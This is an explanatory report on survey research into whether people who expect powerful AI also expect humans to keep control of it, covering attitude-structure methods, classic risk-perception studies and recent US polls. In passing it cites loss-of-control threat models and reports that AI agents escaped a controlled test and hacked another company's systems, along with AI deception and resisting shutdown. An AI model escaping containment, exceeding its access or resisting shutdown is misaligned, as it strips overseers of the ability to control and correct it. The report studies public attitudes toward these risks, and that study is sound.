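# Whether people who expect powerful AI also expect it to be controllable

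## What does it mean to expect powerful AI, and to expect it to be controllable?

A capability expectation is a person's belief about how powerful artificial intelligence (AI) will become, and how soon. A controllability belief is a person's belief about whether humans can direct, correct or stop AI systems. People who expect very powerful AI might be more likely than others to expect humans to lose control of it, or less likely, or the two beliefs might have little to do with each other. The pattern of which beliefs go together across people is called the attitude structure. It is separate from how many people hold each belief, which is all that most headlines about AI polls cover.

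Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. They treat beliefs about capability as one category, which covers what AI systems can do now, how intelligent they are compared with humans, and when they will do tasks as well as people. They also warn that the field mostly lacks established ways to measure the same belief across studies.

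Surveys differ in how much they tell respondents about what powerful AI means. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that in 2023 the median American forecast was two years until artificial general intelligence, five until human-level AI and five until superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans across most fields). Respondents received no definitions of these terms, so it is hard to know what they were forecasting. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gave respondents a long description of "Superhuman AI". The listed abilities included improving itself and planning that can outmanoeuvre human organisations, so anyone who accepts the description has already accepted something about whether such AI can be controlled.

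### Four combinations

Capability and control are separate quantities, at least on paper. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the gap between them as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI is what AI systems can do that matters, and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. The formula is schematic and nobody has units for either term, but it makes plain that a forecast of high C_AI leaves G open. The paper adds that control can be inadequate without AI surpassing humans in every cognitive domain.

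Crossing the two beliefs gives four positions. The people in the table are invented.

| | Expects humans to have control | Expects humans to lack control |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects powerful AI** | An engineer who expects AI to outdo every scientist within ten years, and expects its makers to be able to switch it off | A retired teacher who expects the same AI in the same ten years, and thinks nobody will be able to switch it off |
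| **Expects limited AI** | An accountant who sees AI as a better spreadsheet, useful and easy to turn off | A nurse who thinks chatbots will stay unreliable, and expects companies to push them into every ward regardless |

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) helps to separate two ways the engineer can defend her position. She may think that developers will make systems that robustly pursue the objectives they intend. Or she may doubt that, but still think that safety measures will contain a system with the wrong objectives. The paper notes that whether such measures are enough depends on how capable the system is, and that researchers disagree about whether they can ever be enough for highly capable systems. So the teacher has a reasonable argument for letting her expectations about capability shape her belief about controllability,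 but the engineer can reject it without contradicting herself.

The nurse's view is the easiest to overlook. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, sorts them into an "AI as controllable tool" view and an "AI as uncontrollable agent" view. These labels suit the accountant and the teacher but fit the other two poorly. Yet many people worry about limited AI in bad hands, and they can do so without expecting superintelligence. Brian O'Neill, Quinnipiac University's associate dean of computing and engineering, said when presenting the university's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans.

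### Control by whom, and over what

Writers on AI often leave "control" undefined, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes the research literature for this. It proposes that being in control means being able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Applying this definition requires specifying whose goals are meant, and polls on AI cover at least four answers.

Technical control means that a system's developers and operators can steer it, correct it and shut it down. For example, respondents in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) agree or disagree with a statement that once AI systems are advanced enough, "humans may no longer be able to turn them off".

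Legal control of AI belongs to governments. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 67% of US adults had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. A person could give that answer and still believe that every AI system has a working off switch. The answer reflects institutional trust, which is confidence that companies, governments or scientists will manage AI competently and in the public's interest.

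Another kind of control is society's control over the pace of AI development. Surveys usually ask whether AI is developing too fast, which is a poor guide to whether people think the pace can be controlled. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of US adults said the pace was too fast, but some of them may think a slowdown is feasible. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), a British survey, is more informative because it asked people to explain their answers. It found that 61.8% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and some gave as their reason that technology advances whatever anyone does.

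Personal control means having a say over AI in one's own life. In June 2025, 57% of US adults thought they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and 61% wanted more control over how it was used, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. A year later, Pew asked a narrower version of the question, about doctors, in *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used* (2026).

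In practice, these meanings get mixed together. Eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should prioritise keeping AI "under human control", which could mean an engineer's off switch or a law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a think-tank commentary on polling, covers AI falling out of human control, workers' control over their careers, and the 86% of business leaders who want full ownership and control of the AI they use. These figures concern different kinds of control, so they don't support a single finding.

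These kinds of control can conflict. The loss-of-control paper that distinguishes objectives from safety measures also notes that a system faithful to its developers may leave its users with less control. For example, a shopping assistant that reliably steers customers towards its maker's products does what its maker intends but gives customers less control over what they buy. A person's place in the table therefore depends on which kind of control the pollster means. If the pollster asked the nurse only about off switches, she would be placed beside the accountant.

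### Why the combination matters

People who expect powerful AI can be enthusiastic or afraid, depending on whether they believe it will be controllable. Cave and Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) sorts the visions of AI in 300 fictional and nonfictional works into four hopes, each with a parallel fear, "mediated by the notion of control". For example, the hope of a life free of work is paired with the fear of becoming redundant, and the hope of power over others is paired with the fear that the machines will turn on their owners.

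Cave and colleagues presented short versions of these visions to 1,078 British adults. Asking computers to do more tasks for us excited 29% and concerned 13%. Over-reliance on machines that replace humans in jobs and relationships excited 8% and concerned 51%, though both visions describe machines doing what people now do. But smarter weapons for one's own military, supposedly a hope, also concerned more people than they excited (34% against 17%). The survey compared reactions to different descriptions, which is weaker evidence than comparing people who share a forecast and differ about control. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that persuading people of AI's power will make them all more hopeful or all more worried.

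### What two percentages leave out

A topline is the percentage giving each answer to one poll question, taken alone. Even a single question's toplines are easy to misread. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2023 British poll in which 43% thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits. Quoting only the last two figures would make the public look pessimistic by two to one. Toplines from two questions also do not show how many of the people who gave a certain answer to one gave a certain answer to the other.

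In each of three hypothetical towns of 100 people, 60 people expect powerful AI and 50 expect humans to lose control of AI.

| Invented town | Expect powerful AI | Expect loss of control | Expect both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 40 | +0.41 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 20 | −0.41 |

A correlation measures how closely people's answers to two questions are related. It ranges from −1 (everyone who says yes to one says no to the other) through 0 (knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other) to +1 (the same people say yes to both). Suppose three towns have the same overall percentages on both questions but different correlations between them. In Town A, two thirds of those who expect powerful AI also expect to lose control of it, compared with a quarter of everyone else. In Town B, the share is half in both groups. In Town C, people who expect powerful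 AI are more likely than others to expect it to be controllable.

In the Bryson Gillette survey, 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI, and 66% called the risk of its becoming impossible to control a good reason not to. The share of Americans who hold both views must therefore be between 33% (the two percentages added together minus 100) and 66% (the size of the smaller group). That range is compatible with a strong positive link between the views, no link or a negative one, and only the same people's answers to both questions can show which is true. Calling a risk a good reason for restraint is also different from predicting that it will happen.

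### Controlling, factors and classes

Even if individual answers show a positive correlation between expecting powerful AI and expecting loss of control, something else may explain it. In another invented example, 100 people follow technology news and 100 do not. Among the followers, 80 expect powerful AI and 80 expect loss of control; among the others, 20 expect each. Within each group the two beliefs are unrelated. Across all 200 people, however, they have a correlation of +0.36, purely because followers of the news say yes to both more often. Controlling for a variable means comparing people who are alike on it, and controlling for following the news removes the correlation here.

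A similar but weaker effect appears in real data. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on their knowledge of what AI can already do. High scorers were more likely than low scorers to expect superhuman AI (77% against 54%) and to cite uncontrollability as a reason against it (77% against 52%). Based on the figures for the high, moderate and low groups, knowledge alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.02 between the two answers. The score also gives credit for knowing about AI's capacity to deceive people and resist shutdown, so it partly measures views on control. Adjusting for the score could therefore remove some of the relationship we want to measure.

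In *Utilizing a psychological network approach to improve insights into science attitudes*, Chambon and Rutjens describe a network that links each pair of beliefs by the association that remains after controlling for all the others. Using data from 23 countries, they found that science literacy was associated with less scepticism about genetic modification, vaccines and evolution, but was barely related to climate scepticism.

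A factor is a single underlying score that accounts for many answers together. Suppose Dana rates her worry about job losses, surveillance, fake videos and runaway AI at 9, 8, 9 and 8 out of ten, and Eli rates his at 2, 3, 2 and 3. If most people answer like Dana, like Eli or evenly between them, one score for general worry reproduces nearly all their answers. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research and tools on reasoning, found such a factor behind 16 concerns about AI. It accounted for about half the variation in answers, as one would expect from the average correlation of 0.48 between the concerns. Studies of older technologies found a related "dread factor", in which fear, catastrophe and lack of control tend to cluster. This makes answers about controllability hard to interpret, because a person who agrees that humans will lose control of AI may be reporting a view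 about control or only a general worry about AI.

Latent class analysis sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, while factor analysis places them along a scale. In an invented sample of 100 respondents, 40 expect powerful AI, expect to lose control of it and want a slowdown. Another 40 expect powerful AI, expect to keep control and want no slowdown. The remaining 20 expect neither powerful AI nor loss of control, and want no slowdown. The correlation between expecting powerful AI and expecting loss of control is +0.41, the same as in Town A. Half of the people who expect powerful AI also expect to keep control of it, but the correlation alone could make them all seem frightened.

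Real answers are messier, so the method estimates how large each class is and how likely its members are to give each answer. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) applied it to nine questions about AI risk answered by 5,255 US adults. They objected that the usual methods treat the population as one uniform group. The classes depend on which questions are included and how many classes the analyst keeps, so a class is better read as a summary of answers than as a group whose members would recognise one another.

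### Which belief comes first

None of these methods shows what causes what. In a 2026 poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little about it, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. Pessimism may make people want regulation, seeing the government do nothing may make people pessimistic, or a general distrust of the powerful may lead to both answers.

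It is similarly hard to tell whether beliefs about AI's power shape beliefs about its controllability, or the reverse. The retired teacher may think AI will escape control because she expects it to be so powerful. She may instead have watched companies fail to restrain their chatbots and concluded that powerful AI is coming. Or she may have got both ideas from a film. A single survey would record the same answers in all three cases. Controlling for other variables accounts only for those that were measured, and it still doesn't show which belief led to the other.

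Chambon and Rutjens make the related point that associations found in surveys taken at one moment hold for groups and cannot be read as causal. Even if the two beliefs are linked across people, a person who comes to expect more capable AI may not change her mind about whether it can be controlled. To find out whether she does, researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly, or change one belief in an experiment and see whether the other changes. For instance, they could show a random half of the respondents evidence of rapid AI progress.

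## How did people link power and control for earlier technologies?

Psychologists began asking people about control over dangerous technologies in the 1970s, decades before pollsters asked about AI. In this research tradition, called the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on many qualities, and researchers look for the dimensions behind the ratings. The standard questions cover whether the people exposed to a technology can control the risk and whether it could kill large numbers of people at once. The second is the closest they come to a question about how powerful the technology is.

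### What the raters did

In a 1978 study, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people from the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic group, to judge 30 activities and technologies. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, and kept as close as they could to the original wording.

In 2013, each person scored either the benefits of the 30 items to society or their risks. Those who judged risk considered the chance of dying, ranked the items, gave the safest a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a 20 meant twice as risky. Everyone then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable and, if it was too high, how many times safer the item would have to be.

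Finally, everyone rated all 30 hazards on nine scales from 1 to 7, or 270 ratings per person. Averaging across people gave a table with a row for each hazard and a column for each scale. These are the 2013 averages for nuclear power and bicycles.

| Scale, with the meaning of 7 | Nuclear power | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| People take the risk involuntarily | 5.08 | 1.82 |
| Death comes later, not at once | 4.39 | 3.14 |
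| People exposed don't know the risk | 3.59 | 2.22 |
| Science doesn't know the risk | 2.47 | 2.29 |
| People exposed can control the risk | 2.19 | 5.42 |
| The risk is old | 3.73 | 6.42 |
| It kills many people at once | 5.97 | 2.33 |
| People feel dread about it | 5.28 | 1.61 |
| A mishap is certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 3.42 |

Nuclear power had the lowest control rating and the highest dread rating of all 30 items. Its risk score was 64, compared with 20 for bicycles, although raters thought science understood the two risks about equally well. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had already reported in *Rating the Risks* (1979) that nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality, while X-rays and ordinary electric power had much milder profiles. So neither radiation nor electricity can explain the reaction to nuclear power.

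### From a table to two factors

Across the 30 hazards in the full table, those that people face involuntarily tended to get low control ratings in 2013 (a correlation of −0.80). So did hazards that evoke dread (−0.70) and hazards that kill many people at once (−0.63). At the level of whole technologies, then, people did link destructive power to a lack of control.

Because the nine columns are so strongly correlated, they hold fewer than nine separate pieces of information. Factor analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that reproduces as much of the table's variation as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that reproduces as much of the rest as possible. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, the first sum accounted for 47% of the variation and the second for 37%. A third would have added only 6%.

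Researchers name each factor by looking at its loadings, which are its correlations with the original qualities. One factor correlated with risks being new, delayed and poorly known, so researchers call it the unknown factor. The other correlated with dread, catastrophe and death, and they call it the dread factor. Each hazard can then be plotted on these two axes. In 1978 nuclear power was far from every other hazard on both. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of the 30 hazards on the unknown axis, but raters still dreaded it.

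The dread axis matters most for what the public wants done about a hazard. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a chapter from the 1980s, report that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier laypeople judged it and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' judgments instead followed estimates of annual deaths. They ranked nuclear power 20th of 30 items for risk, while the League of Women Voters ranked it first.

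### Is control part of dread?

Writers on AI often assume that it is. The loadings of controllability in the two studies seem to disagree about it.

| | Loading on the unknown factor | Loading on the dread factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | −0.83 | −0.24 |
| 2013 | −0.34 | −0.88 |

In 1978, lack of control was associated mainly with the unknown factor, and involuntary exposure almost entirely so. In 2013, lack of control was associated mainly with the dread factor, while involuntary exposure was split evenly between the two. Later work by the original team had already shown a similar shift, and by the time of Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), lack of control was a standard part of the dread factor.

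The change is smaller than it looks. When two factors are uncorrelated, one can multiply two qualities' loadings on each factor and add the products, and the result is roughly the correlation between the qualities. For control and dread in 1978 this gives

(−0.83 × 0.67) + (−0.24 × 0.60) ≈ −0.70

which is the same as the correlation that Fox-Glassman and Weber measured directly in 2013. Dreaded hazards got low control ratings to about the same degree both times. What weakened was the tie between lacking control and not knowing the risk, from about −0.64 to −0.36, and that left control closer to the dread factor.

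The 30 hazards also ranked in nearly the same order in both studies, with rank correlations of 0.91 for benefit and 0.83 for risk. But people in 2013 called the present risk acceptable in 66% of their judgments, up from 40%, and their average control rating rose from 3.73 to 4.32. Some of this change may be real, since several of the hazards had become safer. Some may arise because one sample was a local civic group and the other was paid online workers. Fox-Glassman and Weber also say that both samples are too small for an exact comparison of the factors.

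A newer study suggests that control is not always part of dread. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), in the *Journal of Risk Research*, applied factor analysis to Americans' ratings of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Ratings of catastrophe, dread and fatality consistently grouped together, as did ratings of the public's ignorance and scientists' ignorance. For two of the four, however, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. The study covers only two diseases and their vaccines, and AI may differ from all of them. Even so, a survey finding that people dread AI doesn't show that they think it is uncontrollable, so control needs a separate question.

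### Whose control?

It makes sense that control and voluntary exposure sometimes separate from the rest, because both are about the person at risk. The 2013 question was how far someone exposed to the risk could, "by personal skill or diligence, avoid death or serious injury". This is a narrow form of personal control.

The ratings for other items show how much difference that makes. Commercial aviation got 2.68 for control and surgery got 2.71, the lowest scores after nuclear power. Pilots and surgeons have control, but passengers and patients can't do much to save themselves. How far they trust the pilot or surgeon is a separate question. Handguns got 4.92 for control and were also rated the riskiest item.

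So a low rating for nuclear power doesn't show that people thought engineers had lost control of reactors. The retired teacher from the earlier table, who thinks nobody will be able to switch AI off, could choose the same low number as a passenger who is happy to fly.

Slovic and colleagues' work on accidents deals more closely with technical control. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths, but it led to stricter regulation and reduced reactor operation worldwide. Slovic and colleagues argue that people took the accident as a signal that the technology was not understood well enough "to be adequately under control".

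They tested the idea by asking 21 women to rate ten invented accidents, including a partial meltdown that killed one person and a bus that skidded on ice and killed 27. The women's ratings of suffering rose with the number of deaths. Their ratings of how worried they would be, and how much effort should go into preventing a repeat, rose with how much the accident revealed about the hazard. They worried most about accidents that suggested safety controls had broken down and similar accidents would follow.

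In another study, 78 students rated 30 hazards by how much an accident with one or two deaths would serve as a warning to society. The ratings correlated 0.58 with a hazard's position on the dread axis, 0.71 with its position on the unknown axis, and 0.92 with the two combined. By this account, an accident makes people doubt that experts are in control when the technology is both frightening and poorly understood, but a similar accident with a familiar machine does not.

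### AI on the map

The 1978 list did not include AI, but the largest collection of such ratings, the Basel Risk Norms, does. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the norms, which cover 1,004 sources of risk, including vaccination and nuclear energy. One sample of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe each source was on a scale from −100 to 100, and another 2,360 people rated the sources on the nine familiar qualities. Each person saw only some of the list, so about 150 people judged the riskiness of a typical item and nearly 50 rated its qualities.

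Hussain and colleagues published the averages for AI in the study's open data files, but their article discusses the 1,004 hazards as a set. Its findings about the set affect how AI's scores should be read. Two components accounted for almost 80% of the variation, as expected from the older studies, but most of that came from the first. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. The first component correlated 0.82 with perceived risk. It included dread and fatality, and some qualities that should belong to the unknown factor, such as newness, were related to it at least as strongly as to the second component.

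The two-axis map may therefore depend partly on the choice of 30 hazards. Across a thousand hazards, people's ratings look more like a single judgment of how bad each hazard is, plus several smaller considerations. This resembles the general-worry factor that Clearer Thinking found behind concerns about AI, although that factor came from differences between people and this one from differences between hazards.

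The Basel ratings of AI are also old. Hussain and colleagues finished collecting data on 10 October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's public launch. Respondents saw only the words "artificial intelligence" and rated whether the risk was controllable for the individual exposed to it, so again the answers concern personal control. I would treat AI's place among the 1,004 as a baseline from before most people had used a chatbot.

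In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), members of the public rated possible AI developments for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Developments that people thought beneficial scored higher on value (standardized weight +0.710) and ones they thought risky scored lower (−0.504), so benefit counted for somewhat more than risk. Expected likelihood made almost no difference. This is a reason to keep expectations about capability separate from hopes and fears, though the result doesn't include a rating of control.

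### Benefit, risk and feeling

People can see a technology's power as a benefit or a threat, and research on how they weigh the two gives a further prediction about power and control. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a consistent pattern, across technologies from gene technology to nuclear energy, in which people tend to see what they find useful as safer and what they find risky as less beneficial. In reality, useful things are often dangerous too, as surgery and cars are.

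Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues explained the pattern with the affect heuristic, the idea that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from their overall good or bad feeling about it. In their experiments, telling people only about a technology's benefits could change how risky they thought it was.

Fox-Glassman and Weber, however, found no relationship between risk and benefit across their 30 hazards, and neither did the 1978 study. The design helps explain this. In 2013 one group was told to score risks and ignore benefits, and another to score benefits and ignore risks, so a feeling that influenced both of a person's judgments would have been unlikely to show up. Averages also hide differences between people. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1983 analysis in which "polarized" respondents saw highly beneficial activities as low in risk and vice versa, while "trade-off"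 respondents saw some activities as both risky and highly beneficial.

If feelings drive beliefs about AI in the same way, the link between power and control should depend on what people think the power is for. The engineer who expects AI to outdo every scientist may picture cures for diseases, feel good about it, and readily believe that its makers can switch it off. The teacher may see the same abilities as a threat and readily believe that its makers can't. A survey of equal numbers of people like these two might find no correlation between expecting powerful AI and expecting to lose control of it, even though each person's beliefs were closely connected.

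This prediction extrapolates from research on risk and benefit, in which no one rated power. Average ratings of a technology can also be favorable in one respect and unfavorable in another. In 2013, nuclear power had a benefit score of 58, well above the average of about 42, but a very low rating for control.

### Averages are not people

Nearly all of this research compares the average ratings of different hazards. This report asks about differences between people, and the relationship between power and control across people can differ from the relationship across hazards, or even be the opposite. Suppose three people rate a reactor and a bicycle for power and for control, with 7 as the highest rating.

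| Invented rater | Reactor: power | Reactor: control | Bicycle: power | Bicycle: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Cho | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The averages suggest that more power means less control. But of the three people, Ana thinks the reactor is most powerful and also thinks it is most controllable. A psychologist who saw only the bottom row would predict that she is the most worried about losing control of the reactor, when she is actually the least worried.

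Slovic and colleagues went back to the ratings of 95 laypeople to examine this problem. For each of the 30 hazards, they checked whether people who thought it riskier also gave it higher scores on the nine qualities.

| Correlation with perceived risk | Across 30 hazards, using averages | Across people, mean for the 30 hazards | Across people, nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
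| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Controllability | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.14 |

Most of the strong relationships shrank, but they generally kept their direction, which Slovic and colleagues describe as modest support for applying the theory to individuals. Even in the data that gave rise to the dread factor, how controllable someone found a hazard was barely related to how risky they thought it was on any of the three measures.

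Some of the shrinkage comes from measurement. One person's rating includes mistakes and habits, such as a reluctance to use extreme numbers, and averaging smooths these out. A correlation also can't appear unless people disagree. If everyone gives nuclear power a 7 for dread, dread can't explain why some of them think it riskier than others do. Gardner and colleagues avoided this problem in a 1982 study by questioning 367 people with differing views on nuclear power, from Sierra Club members to nuclear engineers. They found many of the same relationships between perceived risk and the other qualities that the studies of averages had found.

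That is encouraging for the general approach, but both analyses relate each quality to perceived risk. Neither reports whether people who thought a reactor more capable of catastrophe also thought it harder to control.

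## What do polls show about whether the public thinks AI can be controlled?

In recent American polls, most adults say they worry about AI harming people, want humans to stay in control of it, and would not let it make important decisions alone. National pollsters rarely ask directly whether people expect humans to stay in control, so readers have to infer this from answers to other questions. The share of Americans who seem troubled about control ranges from a third to eight in ten, depending on the question.

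### Expecting control

The nearest thing to a national figure comes from a web survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) report that 41.5% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, "can only do what humans tell them to do", 33.3% disagreed, and the remaining quarter did neither. Only 7.4% strongly agreed and 7.8% strongly disagreed.

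The University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers asked the same people whether they agreed with several other statements about generative AI. Each statement had seven possible answers. The table combines the three degrees of agreement into one figure and the three degrees of disagreement into another.

| Generative AI systems… | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| can only do what humans tell them to do | 41.5% | 25.2% | 33.3% |
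| can distinguish what is true and false | 25.6% | 25.9% | 48.4% |
| can make the right decisions without human supervision | 22.3% | 25.0% | 52.8% |
| can distinguish what is right and wrong | 20.2% | 24.1% | 55.6% |
| should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions | 65.3% | 23.5% | 11.3% |

Eom and colleagues take these answers to mean that Americans largely see generative AI as having limited agency and constrained autonomy. The evidence for that is mixed. Making "the right decisions" unsupervised requires both acting alone and acting well, so people who expect AI to escape its makers' control and do terrible things would disagree with the statement, as would people who think AI is too weak to act alone. At least 7% of respondents must also have agreed both that a system is responsible for its decisions and that it only follows instructions, which is an odd combination.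 Perhaps they were thinking of the companies' responsibility.

The statement about AI doing only what humans say is a better measure of technical control, but people can agree or disagree with it for different reasons. The accountant from the earlier table would agree because he thinks AI is a better spreadsheet, and the engineer might agree because she thinks its makers are skilled. The nurse might disagree just because a chatbot once made something up. In this survey, 53.3% said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real.

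Respondents had also read short descriptions of generative AI, which called it "a tool", and of AI in general, which mentioned technologies that work "without human supervision". The first phrase suggests human control and the second suggests a lack of it, but nobody tested how much either affected the answers. All of the statements were about existing systems. People responded to them months before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

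The question in the Bryson Gillette survey of autumn 2025 was closer to a forecast. Respondents rated, from 0 to 100, how likely advanced AI was to cause "significant harm to humanity" if developers built it without proper safeguards. Two-thirds put the chance at 61% or more, according to the Future of Life Institute. About half of respondents expected companies to use minimal safeguards when developing expert-level AI, meaning AI as good as skilled human experts across many tasks.

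If two-thirds accept the warning and half expect the condition it depends on, between a sixth and half of Americans hold both views. But the survey asked about harm, and an AI system can do enormous harm while obeying its owner. Those who expect the condition are making a forecast about safeguards, and only some of them will have been thinking about loss of control.

### Worrying about AI that acts on its own

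Almost everyone gives an answer when pollsters ask how worried they are about AI. In a national poll released on 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Among US adults, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for the total of 73% reported in headlines. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated landline and mobile numbers, so people cannot volunteer for its polls.

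*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), which compares five US surveys for the website Our World in Data, describes the 73% as people who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is fair if "a risk" includes a tiny one, but people can be concerned about an outcome they don't expect. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% could reasonably tell Quinnipiac that he is very concerned, because the stakes are so high. The words "could" and "potentially" make that answer even easier to give.

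The opposite mistake also happens. When the Future of Life Institute reported the 0-to-100 ratings, it wrote that two-thirds of adults "worry" that harm is likely. They may well worry, but the ratings were estimates of how likely harm is.

Quinnipiac's question also doesn't specify how AI would threaten survival. A respondent might picture a terrorist designing a virus with a chatbot's help, which involves no loss of technical control. A September poll for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was more specific, and found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The same poll found that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

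A Politico poll from the same month found that most Americans accept AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity, as Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. People who agree that this could happen may still differ enormously about how likely it is.

All three polls came out in a month of alarming news about AI. Quinnipiac introduced its results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Reuters noted that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance of AI posing an existential threat within a decade at more than 10%. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that accompanied the article, 69% of respondents had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. So when the September polls came out, the public had just heard a lot, including from people building AI, about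 losing control of it.

Worry about control is also hard to separate from other worries about AI. The Bryson Gillette survey asked about six risks, and 66% of people called uncontrollability a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Human extinction also got 66%, the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology got 65%, and the lowest, the transformation of human society and values, got 61%. The ratings are so close that people may have been giving much the same answer six times, as one would expect if the general worry that Clearer Thinking found lies behind most of the answers.

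Open-ended questions avoid that problem because the pollster supplies no list of answers. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) polled over 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025, and two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave in their own words were inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. "Control" here seems to mean rules that somebody should enforce. Machines refusing to switch off was not among the main reasons, though the poll came a year before the news stories of 2026.

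### Wanting control

Figures are highest when polls ask people what they want. In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, about eight in ten US adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Associated Press, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Democrats and Republicans largely agreed. About as many adults said the same about protecting workers, while about half said it about promoting innovation and slightly fewer about competing with China.

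Ratings of how important it is for humans to control AI are almost no evidence of whether people expect that control to last. Someone who is sure that AI makers will keep their off switches can call human control extremely important, and so can someone who is sure that they won't. A person who thinks control is guaranteed might even rate it lower, just as few people in a city that has always had clean tap water would name it as a priority.

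One Associated Press interview illustrates the gap between wanting control over AI and expecting it. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the *Terminator* films and said he didn't know where AI would end up, adding, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. It is unclear how he would have answered a question about off switches.

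Pew's 2026 national survey found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If Pew and AP-NORC both measured the country accurately, nearly half of all adults must both want the government to keep AI under human control and doubt that it can regulate AI well.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, conducted online in September 2026, 73% said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Someone could hold this view of efforts so far and believe either that the companies could easily keep control if they tried or that no amount of effort would be enough.

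### Letting AI decide alone

People are much less divided about whether AI should make important decisions without a human. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 online survey that asked 5,154 US adults about hiring, parole, lending, university admissions and who should get a medical procedure first. For each of these, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision unsupervised, and 45% to 54% said AI shouldn't play any part. Another 34% would let AI assist with hiring, and 26% with parole.

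Unfamiliarity can't fully explain this reluctance, because 72% of the sample had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. Doubts about accuracy don't fully explain it either. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans who should read medical scans if AI were proven more accurate than humans. Only 3% chose AI alone, while 81% wanted both AI and a human.

That result bears on the report's main question because it separates capability from control, which few polls do. People did not hand over the decision even when they granted that AI was more capable. But the result doesn't show whether they thought a human could control such a system. A wish for a human check may come from fear that the machine will do something bizarre. It may also come from wanting someone to blame or talk to, or from the sensible idea that two readers catch more tumours than one. The engineer could refuse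 to let AI decide on parole and still be confident that she could switch it off.

The Rutgers and Wisconsin surveys together suggest that more people believe AI is competent to make decisions than would let it make them alone. In the Wisconsin survey, 22.3% thought generative AI could make the right decisions unsupervised, more than double the share who would let AI decide unsupervised in any of the Rutgers examples. The comparison is rough because the samples, dates and questions differ. Still, people can reasonably think AI would get most loan applications right and object to it making the final decision.

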